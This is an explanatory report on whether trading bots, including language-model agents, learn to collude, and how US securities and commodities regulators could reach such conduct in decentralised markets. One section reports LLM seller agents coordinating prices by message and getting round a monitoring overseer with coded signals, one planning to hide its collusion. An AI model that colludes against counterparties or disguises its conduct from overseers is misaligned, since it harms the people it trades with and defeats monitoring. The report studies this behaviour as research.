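# Collusion among autonomous trading bots, and whether SEC and CFTC rules can reach decentralised finance

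## What are trading bots, decentralised exchanges and the two US regulators?

A trading bot is a program that places trades without a person approving each one. Bots have traded on stock and futures exchanges for decades. They now also trade on decentralised exchanges, where software on a public blockchain carries out the trades and the people behind the trades may be unknown. The two US agencies that police trading are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their rules were developed for people who make agreements and companies that run exchanges.

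In an invented example, two bots whose owners have never met both receive a signal that a token is worth $12 more than its current price. For simplicity, all their orders fill at one price, which rises by $1 for every 1,000 tokens they buy in total. If each bot buys the amount that earns it the most given the other's purchase, each buys 4,000 tokens, the price rises by $8 and each earns $16,000. This is the competitive benchmark, which economists call a Nash equilibrium because neither trader can gain by changing only its own trade. If each buys only 3,000 tokens, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18,000. This is the cartel benchmark, because no other total gives the pair a higher joint profit.

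The restraint is fragile because a bot that bought 4,500 tokens while its rival kept to 3,000 would earn $20,250 and leave the rival with $13,500. Human cartels deal with this temptation through promises and threats. Bots that learn from experience may need neither if larger orders from either one have regularly led to larger orders from the other and lower profits for both. When the restraint holds, the people who sell to the bots get $2 less per token than they would under competition. If the exchange is a program that no company runs, an investigator will find no emails between the bots' owners and perhaps no firm that knows their names.

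### How bots decide what to trade

The simplest bots follow fixed rules, such as "buy a token on one exchange and sell it on another whenever the price gap exceeds the fees". Much automated trading on blockchains still works this way. *AIDA* (2026), a study of how outages at AI companies affect such trading, distinguishes between building these bots and running them. Language models now help to write strategies and test them against a copy of the blockchain, but the live code monitors the market and submits trades without using a language model.

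A learning bot finds its strategy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with trading profits as the reward. It estimates what each possible trade is worth in each situation, usually makes the trade with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and adjusts its estimates based on the resulting profits. It can adapt to a rival without being programmed to recognise one, because the rival's behaviour affects the prices and profits it learns from. In some simulations, bots with only this indirect information about each other have earned well above what they would earn by competing.

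Language-model agents are the newest kind of trading bot. Unlike older systems that only predicted prices, they typically take in market information, store past experience, reason about what to do, place trades and adapt to the results (Xia, You and colleagues, *Agentic Trading*, 2026). Learning bots and language-model agents are both autonomous trading agents, meaning bots that choose their own strategy. An agent's deployer is the person or firm that sets it trading and supplies its money.

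Agents vary in how much they choose for themselves. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. About every five minutes, each agent had to buy, sell or do nothing. Its owner could write instructions in plain language and set five sliders, including ones for trade size and appetite for risk. When the two conflicted, the sliders took precedence. In a later system from the same laboratory, which employs the paper's authors, written instructions routinely overrode the slider for trading frequency. An outsider who saw only the trades could not tell which parts of the strategy came from the owner, the model or the platform's designers.

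Ordinary investors can now use such agents too. Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage, opened its app to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information. The agents can trade the money in those accounts without a person approving each transaction. By late September, the company's count had passed 150,000, according to *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026). That is about 0.5% of Robinhood's roughly 29 million users, and some of the accounts may trade rarely.

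The label "agent" deserves more suspicion on blockchains. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) picked ten prominent projects that advertised AI investment agents and found that only three actively traded pooled funds. The rest gave advice, ran simulations or moved deposits among interest-earning schemes. Their data end in November 2025 and the ten projects were not a random sample, so the study is better evidence of exaggerated marketing than of how many agents trade today.

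### Order books and market makers

Most stock and futures exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose the best offer to buy ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, is $1,999 and the best offer to sell is $2,001. Someone who wants to trade immediately can buy at $2,001 or sell at $1,999. A market maker posts offers on both sides and earns the $2 difference, called the spread, when one trader sells it an ETH and another buys one from it.

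A market maker loses money to traders who know more about an asset's value. If an informed trader learns that ETH is really worth $2,050 and buys it at $2,001, the market maker loses $49. The market maker earns the money back from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to value, such as needing cash for a house. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces this account to two models from 1985. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the spread compensates the market maker for losses to informed traders. In Kyle's, the market maker sets the price from the total of all orders, and an informed trader hides among the noise traders.

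Kyle's model also explains why bots would limit their orders. Each extra order from an informed trader pushes the price against that trader, so even one acting alone buys less, out of self-interest, than the information would seem to justify. When two traders have the same information, each one's orders also raise the price for the other. Competing traders have no reason to consider this effect on each other, and collusion begins when they act as if they did. Proving collusion therefore requires an estimate of how much competing traders would have bought, because small orders alone don't prove it.

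### Exchanges made of code

A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many computers each keep a copy and add new transactions in batches, called blocks, under shared rules. People hold assets on a blockchain under addresses, which are strings of characters that anyone can create without giving a name. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when someone triggers it. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of financial services that smart contracts run, and one of the main services is trading assets. EconoTimes' *DEXs Accounted for 19.8% of Combined CEX and DEX Spot Volume* reports that decentralised exchanges had a trading volume of $279 billion in September 2026, compared with $1.13 trillion on exchanges that companies run.

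Many of these exchanges have no order book. They use an automated market maker, a smart contract that holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by formula from the amounts in the pool. The best-known formula is

x × y = k

where x is the amount of one asset, y the amount of the other, and k a number that a trade must leave unchanged. Take a pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC (a token designed to stay at one dollar), and ignore fees. Then k is 100 × 200,000 = 20,000,000, and the pool's price for a very small trade is 200,000 ÷ 100 = 2,000 USDC per ETH.

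A buyer now pays 10,000 USDC into the pool, bringing its USDC balance to 210,000. To keep k the same, the pool must hold 20,000,000 ÷ 210,000 ≈ 95.24 ETH. The buyer receives the difference, about 4.76 ETH, at an average price of 2,100 USDC. The price for the next small trade rises to 2,205 USDC. For any payment of d USDC, the buyer gets x × d ÷ (y + d) ETH, so larger orders get steadily worse prices, and the same order moves the price more in a small pool than in a large one.

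The order of trades also affects the price. If a second buyer pays 10,000 USDC straight afterwards, that buyer gets only about 4.33 ETH, so a place ahead of someone else in the block is worth money. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Searchers use bots, of the kind whose trades *AIDA* tracks, to look for that profit. A builder takes their bids and assembles the block.

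The pool's assets come from depositors, who earn a fee on each trade. The fee was 0.3% of each swap in the pools used by Barton and colleagues' agents. Depositors also bear the risk that a market maker used to bear, because the formula changes the pool's price only when someone trades with it. Suppose ETH has just risen to $2,205 on other exchanges, while the pool still offers it at around $2,000. The buyer who pays 10,000 USDC receives ETH worth $10,500, and the depositors lose the $500 difference.

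Such a pool can keep running without a company. A company may have written the contract, and one often runs the front end, the website or wallet most people use to reach it. If the front end closes, a bot can still call the contract directly. The record of trades is public, but it identifies traders only by address. Yu and colleagues examined projects whose agents had public addresses and still could not establish whether software or a person had started a given trade.

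### Collusion, manipulation and herding

People often use these three words for any case of many bots moving together, though they describe different conduct and call for different evidence.

Collusion means that rivals hold back from competing so that they all earn more than they would by competing. The two bots that each bought 3,000 tokens did this. If their owners had arranged it, there would be an agreement to prove. Collusion is tacit if the bots reached it without agreement or communication, and every trade is then genuine, made with real money at the price the market offered.

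Market manipulation is conduct that creates a false price or a false impression of trading. For example, one owner with two addresses can sell a token back and forth between them to make it seem in demand. Unlike collusion, this doesn't require rivals to hold back from competing, and a single bot following fixed rules can do it. US law adds further conditions, especially about the trader's intent. Manipulation and collusion can overlap, as when several bots work together to fake a price.

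Herding is when traders make similar trades without any strategy towards one another. In the trial that Barton and colleagues describe, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour on 1 March 2026, with purchases peaking at 441 a minute. All the agents ran the same language model, on prompts built from shared templates, in a market of only twelve tokens, so they could trade alike without conspiring, though the pattern might look like a conspiracy on a chart. They also did not hold back to keep the price low, as a buyers' cartel would. Of the 82 launch-day buyers that still held their tokens when the researchers checked, 89% were losing money.

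The later system shows one cause of herding more clearly. Its agents saw a list of the three assets that had gained most, and they picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. The market data for the two assets were statistically alike, so the choice of what to display had steered hundreds of agents the same way. Herding can still hurt people by driving prices up and then down. But trades that match in time and direction are weak evidence of collusion unless something also shows that the traders gave up profitable trades for a joint gain.

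### What the SEC and the CFTC regulate

The SEC oversees securities, which include shares, bonds and, roughly, other investments in an enterprise that someone else runs. The CFTC oversees derivatives, mainly futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) and swaps (contracts to exchange payments that depend on a price or rate). The SEC, however, oversees swaps on a single security. In commodity spot markets, where people buy the commodity itself for immediate delivery, the CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation but does not supervise exchanges day to day as it does futures exchanges.

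One bot can trade ETH, ETH futures and tokens that represent company shares within a minute, but different rules apply to each. The CFTC treats ETH as a commodity, so it could sue someone who rigged the price in the ETH pool, though it has no general power to license the pool as a spot exchange. If the pool traded ETH futures, the CFTC's rules for derivatives venues would apply. If it traded the share tokens, the case would belong to the SEC.

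In March 2026, the two agencies tried to make this division easier to work with. In the SEC and CFTC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which replaced one from 2018, they acknowledge that automated trading on blockchains blurs the line between their fields. They agree to work on joint product definitions and a suitable framework for crypto assets, consult each other early in investigations that may overlap, and coordinate surveillance. They also plan to coordinate purchases of blockchain data and the tools to analyse it, which is directly relevant to bots that trade in both fields. Better data may help them find a colluding bot, but the memorandum creates no binding duties and leaves each agency's jurisdiction unchanged, so they gain no new power over the bot's owner.

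Congress would ordinarily be the one to grant more power over spot markets, but the CLARITY Act, a bill to set up a framework for digital assets, was still pending there in August 2026. That month the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, told his staff to explore crypto market rules under the agency's existing powers in case the bill kept stalling, according to the law firm Orrick's bulletin *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026).

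Both agencies have two kinds of rules. Conduct rules ban fraud and manipulation, and they apply to everyone who trades in a market the agency covers, from banks to individuals running bots. Registration rules apply only to certain businesses, such as exchanges, brokers, dealers and clearing houses, which must register with an agency, keep records and submit to inspection. Many must also identify their customers or watch for suspicious trades. In 2026, regulators granted some crypto software relief from registration.

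On an ordinary exchange, the two sorts of rule support each other because registered firms keep the records an agency needs to catch manipulators. A pool that no company runs may have no registered firm to keep those records. The conduct rules still apply to its traders, but the agency has to identify them from the blockchain. Even if the agency identified the owners of the two bots, a conduct rule would apply to them only if buying 3,000 tokens instead of 4,000 counts as fraud or manipulation.

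## Can trading bots learn to collude without being told to?

In simulations, trading bots can learn to collude without being told to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports simulations in which bots traded against each other, instructed only to maximise their own profits. The bots earned well above the competitive benchmark across a wide range of market conditions. When they could roughly infer a rival's trades from prices, they learned to punish a rival that traded too much. When prices were too noisy for that, a flaw in the learning process made the bots avoid large orders, and each profited because its rivals did the same.

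### Why holding back pays, and cheating pays more

Kyle's model gives exact numbers for two traders with the same information. In each period an asset takes a new value, which differs from its average by v, and the two traders learn v in advance. Noise traders place random orders that total u. Both v and u average zero and have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 1. The market maker moves the price by λ for each unit of total orders.

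Each informed trader orders β × v, so β measures how hard it trades on its information. Over many periods, trader 1 earns an average of

β₁ × (1 − λ × (β₁ + β₂))

per period. The part in brackets is the share of the gap between price and value that remains after both traders' orders have moved the price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, hold λ at √2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.47, its level under competition.

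If trader 2's choice is given, trader 1 earns the most at β₁ = (1 − λβ₂) ÷ 2λ. When both traders follow this rule, each trades 1 ÷ 3λ ≈ 0.71 per unit of value, which is the competitive benchmark. The cartel benchmark is a total of 1 ÷ 2λ, of which each member would trade half, about 0.53. Each would then earn 9/8 of the competitive profit. The proportions are the same as in the earlier example of two bots buying a token worth $12 more than its price:

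| | Order per unit of value | Average profit | Tokens bought | Profit on the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | 0.236 | 4,000 | $16,000 |
| Both keep to the cartel | 0.53 | 0.265 | 3,000 | $18,000 |
| One cheats | 0.80 | 0.298 | 4,500 | $20,250 |
| Its rival, still holding back | 0.53 | 0.199 | 3,000 | $13,500 |

Cheating raises a trader's profit by 12.5% and cuts the rival's by a quarter. If the two met only once, each would expect the other to cheat and the cartel would never form.

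Repetition changes this, because the rival can respond. Suppose each trader keeps to the cartel until someone cheats and then competes forever, a strategy that economists call a grim trigger. In the token example, the cheat gains $2,250 once and then loses $2,000 in every later period. How much those losses matter today depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value now of a dollar earned next period. The threat deters cheating if

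2,250 ≤ 2,000 × δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Almost any trader meets that condition. A bot that trades every few minutes has little reason to value its next profit much less than its current one.

The harder condition to meet is that the rival must notice the cheating. In Kyle's market, traders see the total of all orders, or the price, but not each other's orders. When the asset is worth one unit more than average, cheating raises the expected total from 1.06 to 1.33. Random orders typically move the total by about 1 in either direction, so a trader who punished every suspicious rise would often punish a rival who had not cheated.

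The fixed λ also makes this cartel look more profitable than it often would be. If the market maker adjusted its pricing to the smaller orders, each member would trade 0.5 per unit of value and earn only about 6% more than under competition.

### Learning from a table of past profits

The idea that software could learn to collude on its own came from research on shop prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms whose software repeatedly set prices for competing products. In 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, the programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge and far above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, a period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually returned to their earlier level. Earlier simulations had also produced high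 prices, but Calvano and colleagues were the first to document clearly that learning programs used punishment to keep them high.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that Dou and colleagues later used for trading. A Q-learning bot keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, that it can recognise and a column for every order it can place. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total profit that will follow from placing that order in that state, with later profits discounted. After each trade the bot updates one entry:

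new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × best Q in the next state]

Here s is the state, x the order, ρ the discount factor and α the weight on new experience. Dou and colleagues set α at 0.01 and ρ at 0.95. Suppose an entry is 100, the trade earns 8, and the highest entry in the next state is 110. The new experience is worth 8 + 0.95 × 110 = 112.5, so the entry rises to 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 112.5 = 100.125.

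The last term in the formula lets a bot learn from punishment. If a large order today regularly leads to a state with poor profits, that state's low Q-values reduce the estimate for the large order.

### Setting the bots to trade

Dou and colleagues extended Kyle's model in two ways. First, two or more informed traders meet in every period to trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Second, the noise traders are joined by investors who ignore news about the asset's value and buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, as some retail traders who follow price charts do. The market maker weighs the cost of holding unsold stock against the cost of setting a wrong price.

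These investors matter because they absorb the informed traders' orders. When there are many of them, the market maker mostly balances buyers and sellers, and the informed traders can trade heavily enough to visibly move the price. When there are few, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's true value from the orders it receives, as in Kyle's original model. Informed traders then have to trade cautiously to avoid giving their information away, and the price reveals little about any one of them. Reducing the noise makes a cheat no easier to spot in that case, because informed traders shrink their orders in proportion to the noise that hides them.

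In the main experiments, two Q-learning bots replaced the informed traders. Each bot's state consisted of the last period's price, the last period's asset value and the current asset value. By comparing the first two, a bot could detect whether the price had moved more than it should have. With 31 price levels, ten asset values and 15 order sizes, each bot had 46,500 Q-values to learn, one for each order size in each of 3,100 states. The bots placed orders at random at first, then gradually chose the order with the highest Q-value more often. The chance of a random order took about 1.4 million encounters with a given asset value to halve.

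Each experiment had 1,000 separate sessions. A session counted as finished only when no bot's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. Dou and colleagues then scored the bots' profits on an index:

(bots' profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The score is zero when the bots earn the competitive profit and one when they earn the cartel profit. In the token example, a profit of $17,500 for each bot would score 0.75.

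### How bots come to punish a price jump

With little noise and many investors who ignore information, the bots learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy: trade cautiously until the price moves suspiciously far, then trade aggressively for a while. Green and Porter described this kind of cartel in 1984, with human managers in mind. The bots reached it by a longer route:

1. At the start, both bots mostly place random orders. Against a rival acting at random, large orders earn the most, so their Q-values rise.
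2. As random orders become rare, both bots choose large ones. The price now moves strongly with the asset's value and leaves little profit for either. The Q-values of large orders slowly fall in every state.
3. In states where the last price moved only moderately, they eventually fall below the Q-values of small orders, which the bots still try occasionally. Once both bots place small orders, the price keeps moving moderately and the same kind of state returns. Profits are good there, so the Q-values of small orders climb further.
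4. After a strong price move, large orders remain the best choice because the rival is placing them too. A bot that trades too much therefore pushes the price into a state in which its rival trades hard as well.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains why collusion cannot begin during the first step. A rival that acts at random never punishes anyone, so a bot gains nothing by showing restraint.

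The index averaged about 0.75 in this setting, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. To check that punishment was responsible, Dou and colleagues forced one bot to place an oversized order for a single period after training. That bot earned more in that period, and its rival lost money. In the next period both bots traded aggressively and earned less than usual, and the period after that brought a weaker punishment.

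Another test added an unexpected random order to the market without interfering with the bots. On average, the bots did not respond to an extra order equal to 0.25% of a bot's usual order. Their responses to extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% were all similar in size, as expected if the bots react to a threshold. These bots punished price changes caused by random orders as readily as those caused by cheating, because the price looked the same in both cases.

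In the most convincing test, the bots could no longer observe the last period's price, and the index fell to zero. Even when they could observe it, the cartel was imperfect, because their strategies only approximately met economists' standard for a stable punishment scheme. But no small change in a bot's strategy would have raised its profits.

### How bots come to avoid large orders

When there was a lot of noise, or few investors who ignored information, the bots never learned to punish. They still earned more than they would have under competition, because they had given up on large orders too early. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning.

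The token example shows how this happens. Suppose one bot keeps to 3,000 tokens and the other is choosing between 3,000 and 4,500. Without noise, the larger order earns $20,250 and the smaller one $18,000. Then suppose random orders push the price up or down by $5, with equal chances. If the price goes up, the larger order loses $2,250 while the smaller one still earns $3,000. If it goes down, the larger order earns $42,750 and the smaller one $33,000. The larger order still earns more on average, but it does worse than the smaller one when the price goes up.

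A Q-learning bot corrects its overestimates more readily than its underestimates. If good luck leads it to overrate a large order, it keeps placing that order, and the results soon correct the estimate. If bad luck leads it to underrate the order, it stops placing it, and the low estimate remains. Occasional random orders could correct this, but with enough noise they are too few and their results too misleading. Large orders are affected more than small ones because a given price shock costs more on a larger order. Eventually both bots settle on small orders, which they value accurately, while their estimates for the orders they have abandoned remain wrong.

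When one bot was forced to trade more, its rival did not punish it. The bot profited at the rival's expense, and both returned to their earlier behaviour in the next period. Dou and colleagues also made the bots more patient by raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95. The index hardly moved in the high-noise market, but it rose in the low-noise one, where deviating could bring future punishment. Tran and Yu, who forced Q-learning traders to deviate, also attribute the bots' restraint mainly to this bias.

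Over-pruning is more fragile than a price trigger because a deployer who noticed the mistake could place larger orders and keep the gains. In the token example, with shocks of $5 either way, the deployer would need nearly 600 trades of each size before the $2,250 advantage exceeded twice its standard error. A busy trading firm could run that test quickly, but real markets may be much noisier, and the firm would first have to suspect that a profitable bot could do better.

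### What happens to everyone else

When many investors ignore information, the profit index falls and then rises as noise increases. At low noise, prices are a clear enough signal for the bots to punish effectively. The index falls as noise makes punishment harder, then rises again at still higher levels because more noise means more over-pruning. Price triggers account for most of the collusion up to a noise level of about 2.7 in the model's units, and over-pruning accounts for most of it above about 20. When few investors ignore information, over-pruning is the only mechanism at any level of noise.

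Both kinds of collusion harm the market in the same three ways. Prices contain less information, because the informed traders' orders are smaller relative to the noise. In the Kyle example, the variance of informed orders falls from 2 times that of the noise under competition to 1.125 times in a cartel. Mispricing increases. When the token is worth $12 more than its starting price, the price rises by $6 instead of $8, which leaves it $6 too low rather than $4. The market also becomes less liquid, which in this model means that the market maker takes on more of each random order.

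Who loses money to the bots depends on who else is trading. In the low-noise experiment with many chart-following investors, each bot earned about 54 per period in the model's units, and those investors lost about 108 in total. In the high-noise version, the bots earned about the same, but noise traders lost 20 and chart-following investors lost 88. The market maker broke even in both. These figures cover all of the bots' trading profits, most of which they would also have earned under competition.

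Market-making bots can also learn to charge more than the competitive price. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had Q-learning bots quote prices to customers, some of whom knew more than the bots did. The bots learned to protect themselves against informed customers but also added a markup to the competitive price, and the markup was larger when the results of each trade were noisier. The bots had no memory of past prices, so they could not have punished a rival for undercutting. Colliard explains in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* that noise makes it hard for a bot to tell whether a price cut is profitable, and that the bots stop experimenting too soon.

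Colliard and colleagues also report that the bots' markup grew when informed customers became less of a threat, the reverse of what the competitive benchmark predicts. Quoted spreads responded more to an increase in that threat than to a decrease, so customers soon paid more when conditions worsened but did not get the full benefit when they improved. Learning errors can therefore raise prices on either side of a trade, with no retaliation for an investigator to find.

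### Is it collusion if nobody agreed?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion", which by his count appears in one form or another 322 times in their 44 pages. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, yet Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there is no agreement, communication or intent.

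This is a fair point about ordinary English, but economists use the word differently. For Calvano and colleagues, collusion means a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level, whether or not the firms communicate. The price-trigger bots fit this definition well, since they punished oversized orders and lost their extra profits when they could no longer see the price that guided the punishment.

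Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the over-pruning bots do not fit this definition. They use a broader one, under which traders collude if they earn more than the competitive benchmark and each could gain for a period by cheating at the others' expense. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) recommends treating collusion as a narrower case of prices above the competitive level. The distinction matters in practice because a ban on punishing rivals would not affect bots that never punish, even though their customers also pay too much.

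Brown's title claims instead that the result is just how markets work. Informed traders limit their orders out of self-interest, as Kyle's model predicts, but the competitive benchmark of 0.71 per unit of value already includes that restraint, and the index measures only how far orders fall below it. The extra restraint causes a real loss to the other side of the trade, whether or not the law would find an agreement behind it.

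### Would it happen outside a simulation?

The bots took a very long time to learn. At one trade a second, day and night, 20 million periods would last about 230 days and 50 billion about 1,600 years. Markets change much faster than that, and no deployer would pay for years of random orders. Calvano and colleagues describe the time scale as an open issue even for their pricing programs, which needed only hundreds of thousands of rounds.

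Dou and colleagues reply that firms don't train such bots in live markets. Hedge funds often train them in simulated ones. All 1,000 sessions of an experiment took at most six hours on a cluster of 400 processor cores. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that, in the simplified market Calvano and colleagues used, more advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster in some runs. It also cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose gradually after pricing algorithms spread, which is consistent with the software needing time to learn.

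However, collusion learned in a simulation may not carry over to the market. The bots in these experiments learned together, adapting to each other for millions of periods. Rival firms would normally train their bots separately, and a bot that learned to cooperate with one partner may not recognise another's signals. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which collusion broke down when learned strategies moved from the training environment to the market. This seems a more serious problem for price triggers, which need both bots to respond to the same signal, than for over-pruning, which only needs both to have made the same mistake.

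Q-learning may also be the wrong algorithm to study. Dou and colleagues say that it is widely used in practice and underlies many more powerful methods. The survey finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in pricing, and notes that collusion can depend on details, including how much the programs experiment. With enough random experimentation, the programs did not collude. Collusion can also depend on whether a bot updates its estimate of what an action earns only for the action it took, or for every action it could have taken. Dou and colleagues had their bots update only the action taken, because updating the others requires knowing how the market works. A bot trading against a public price formula may know enough to work out what a larger order would have earned, which should make it less prone to over-pruning.

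Some researchers doubt even the evidence of punishment. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes an analysis in which programs that experiment at the same time and adapt slowly produce both high prices and apparent retaliation, with neither causing the other. That may be true of some pricing experiments, but it is harder to reconcile with the fact that the trading bots lost all their extra profit once they could no longer see past prices.

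Evidence on whether more advanced algorithms collude more is mixed. The same work cites two studies in which market makers trained by deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, reached tacit collusion, one of them with spreads above the competitive level. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Possnig that another family of learning algorithms can settle on collusion if the programs observe more than the last period's price. The firms in that model choose quantities, which is close to choosing order sizes. But in a 2024 study by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, cited by Tran and Yu, deep-learning pricing programs ended up closer to competition than simpler ones did. In Dou and colleagues' own experiments, giving the bots a longer memory strengthened collusion through price triggers, but the researchers warn that limiting memory or complexity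 could make over-pruning worse.

The remaining objection is that high profits attract competitors. In the token example, if a third bot with the same information joins the two that buy 3,000 tokens each, its best choice is also to buy 3,000. The price then rises by $9 instead of $6, and each bot earns $9,000, half of what each cartel member earned before. The original two haven't changed their orders, but they are no longer holding back, because 3,000 tokens is what each of three competing bots would buy. An investigator who miscounted the informed traders could therefore mistake competition for a cartel, or the reverse.

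The newcomer could join the cartel instead. Three colluding bots would buy 2,000 tokens each and earn $12,000, a third more than under competition, but each would have more to gain by cheating, so the discount factor needed to deter cheating rises from 0.53 to 0.57. In the simulations, collusion weakened as participants were added but did not disappear quickly. Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion among three or four firms. Dou and colleagues tested between two and nine bots. Their collusion index fell as the number of bots grew when noise was high, and from four bots onwards when noise was low, while prices became more informative. Colliard and colleagues also found smaller markups with more market makers.

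New competitors can remedy collusion only if they can get the information that makes the trade profitable. Anyone with a little money can open an account or create a blockchain address, but perhaps only two or three firms have a good private forecast, and their bots are the most likely to collude in this way.

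## Do bots built on language models collude, and how can anyone tell?

Bots built on language models sometimes reach cartel-like prices and often write about cooperating. But in the most direct tests so far, they have rarely punished a rival for cheating. Tran and Yu forced agents to cheat in copies of a running market. Only one of the nine pricing models that had instructions but no training for the task punished the cheating. None of the trading models punished it unless the researchers told them to.

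Concern about collusion between bots built on language models began with shop prices. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents running GPT-4, an OpenAI model, set prices for competing products. The agents charged 30–40% more than the competitive price, according to *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). The agents also wrote about avoiding price wars, and each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous one. Later studies have tested whether such evidence is enough to show collusion.

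### Sellers that could message each other

Agrawal and colleagues studied the same question in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers, as they do on an order book. Five language-model agents acted as sellers and five as buyers, trading metal on a simulated exchange for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. After every round, software matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price of each trade halfway between its bid and ask. The agents kept notes from round to round.

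The sellers could send each other one message per round in ten of the twenty main sessions. The prompt did not suggest colluding. Further sessions used a different model, added an overseer or put pressure on the sellers. The agents ran GPT-4.1 unless the table lists another model.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
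| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers, buyers of both models | $91.44 | $603 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, buyers of both models | $88.63 | $536 |
| Sellers and buyers of both models | $89.37 | $638 |

Sellers that could message each other coordinated more, judging by another model's scores of their private reasoning on a scale from 1 to 4. Their asking prices were higher and grew more alike over the session, but they earned less on average than sellers that could not communicate. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with about 80 without messages. They lost sales by holding out for high prices, so this was more an attempted cartel than a working one. There were only ten sessions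 per condition, and the 95% confidence intervals for both price and profit overlap.

Sellers running GPT-4.1 coordinated more than sellers running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude sellers lowered their prices more readily to get a trade. Mixing the two models did not reduce the sellers' profits.

The overseer was another model that read the sellers' messages. The prompt warned sellers that they would lose their licences if they colluded. If the overseer gave any message its highest score, every seller was limited to five characters per message from then on. Prices fell, although some sellers kept signalling with arrows or the word "wait". One seller planned to seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

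The chief executive put pressure on sellers with a message threatening to decommission any that failed to keep healthy margins. Prices rose to about $96, with or without the overseer. But the message also said management scored sellers on the average price of their completed trades, which gave each seller a reason to refuse low bids whatever its rivals did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the high prices may not have required collusion.

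Their use of $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price is also a problem, because supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, with five sellers wanting to sell and five buyers wanting to buy. A price of $96 shows that the sellers got most of the gains from trade, which they could have done by bargaining hard, without colluding.

### Markets that miss the competitive price anyway

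A better benchmark comes from a 1962 experiment in which the economist Vernon Smith had people trade in a double auction. Each knew only their own limit (the most they could pay or the least they could accept), yet prices approached the competitive level within a few rounds. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language-model agents in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had limits spread evenly from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply and demand balance only at a price of $2.00, with six trades.

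The agents traded for five rounds and could not message each other. In the last round of the human experiment, the average price was $2.03 and there were six trades. Averaged over ten runs, GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human result, with a price of $2.13 and 6.2 trades. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ended at $2.24 with 4.1 trades, and GPT-5.4 ended at $1.82 with 3.5 trades.

The agents' bargaining habits may be enough to explain both the Gemini sellers' prices and the GPT-5.4 buyers' prices, though an investigator looking only at price might suspect each group of running its own cartel. Most agents improved the best offer in one-cent steps. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed, and many rounds ended before profitable trades could happen. Agrawal and colleagues had interpreted one-cent price cuts as a possible signal of willingness to cooperate. Struski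 and colleagues warn against this interpretation, because agents that merely copy or narrowly beat visible offers behave the same way.

The experiments did not test whether agents would punish a cheat, so they cannot rule out collusion. But a stable cartel would be surprising among eleven sellers who exchanged no messages and traded for only five rounds. The results are better evidence that language-model traders can miss the competitive price for reasons other than collusion, so missing it does not establish a cartel.

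### Forcing an agent to cheat

Tran and Yu tested for punishment directly in Kyle's trading model and in a pricing game where two firms sell similar products that cost them $1 each. The competitive price in that game is about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92.

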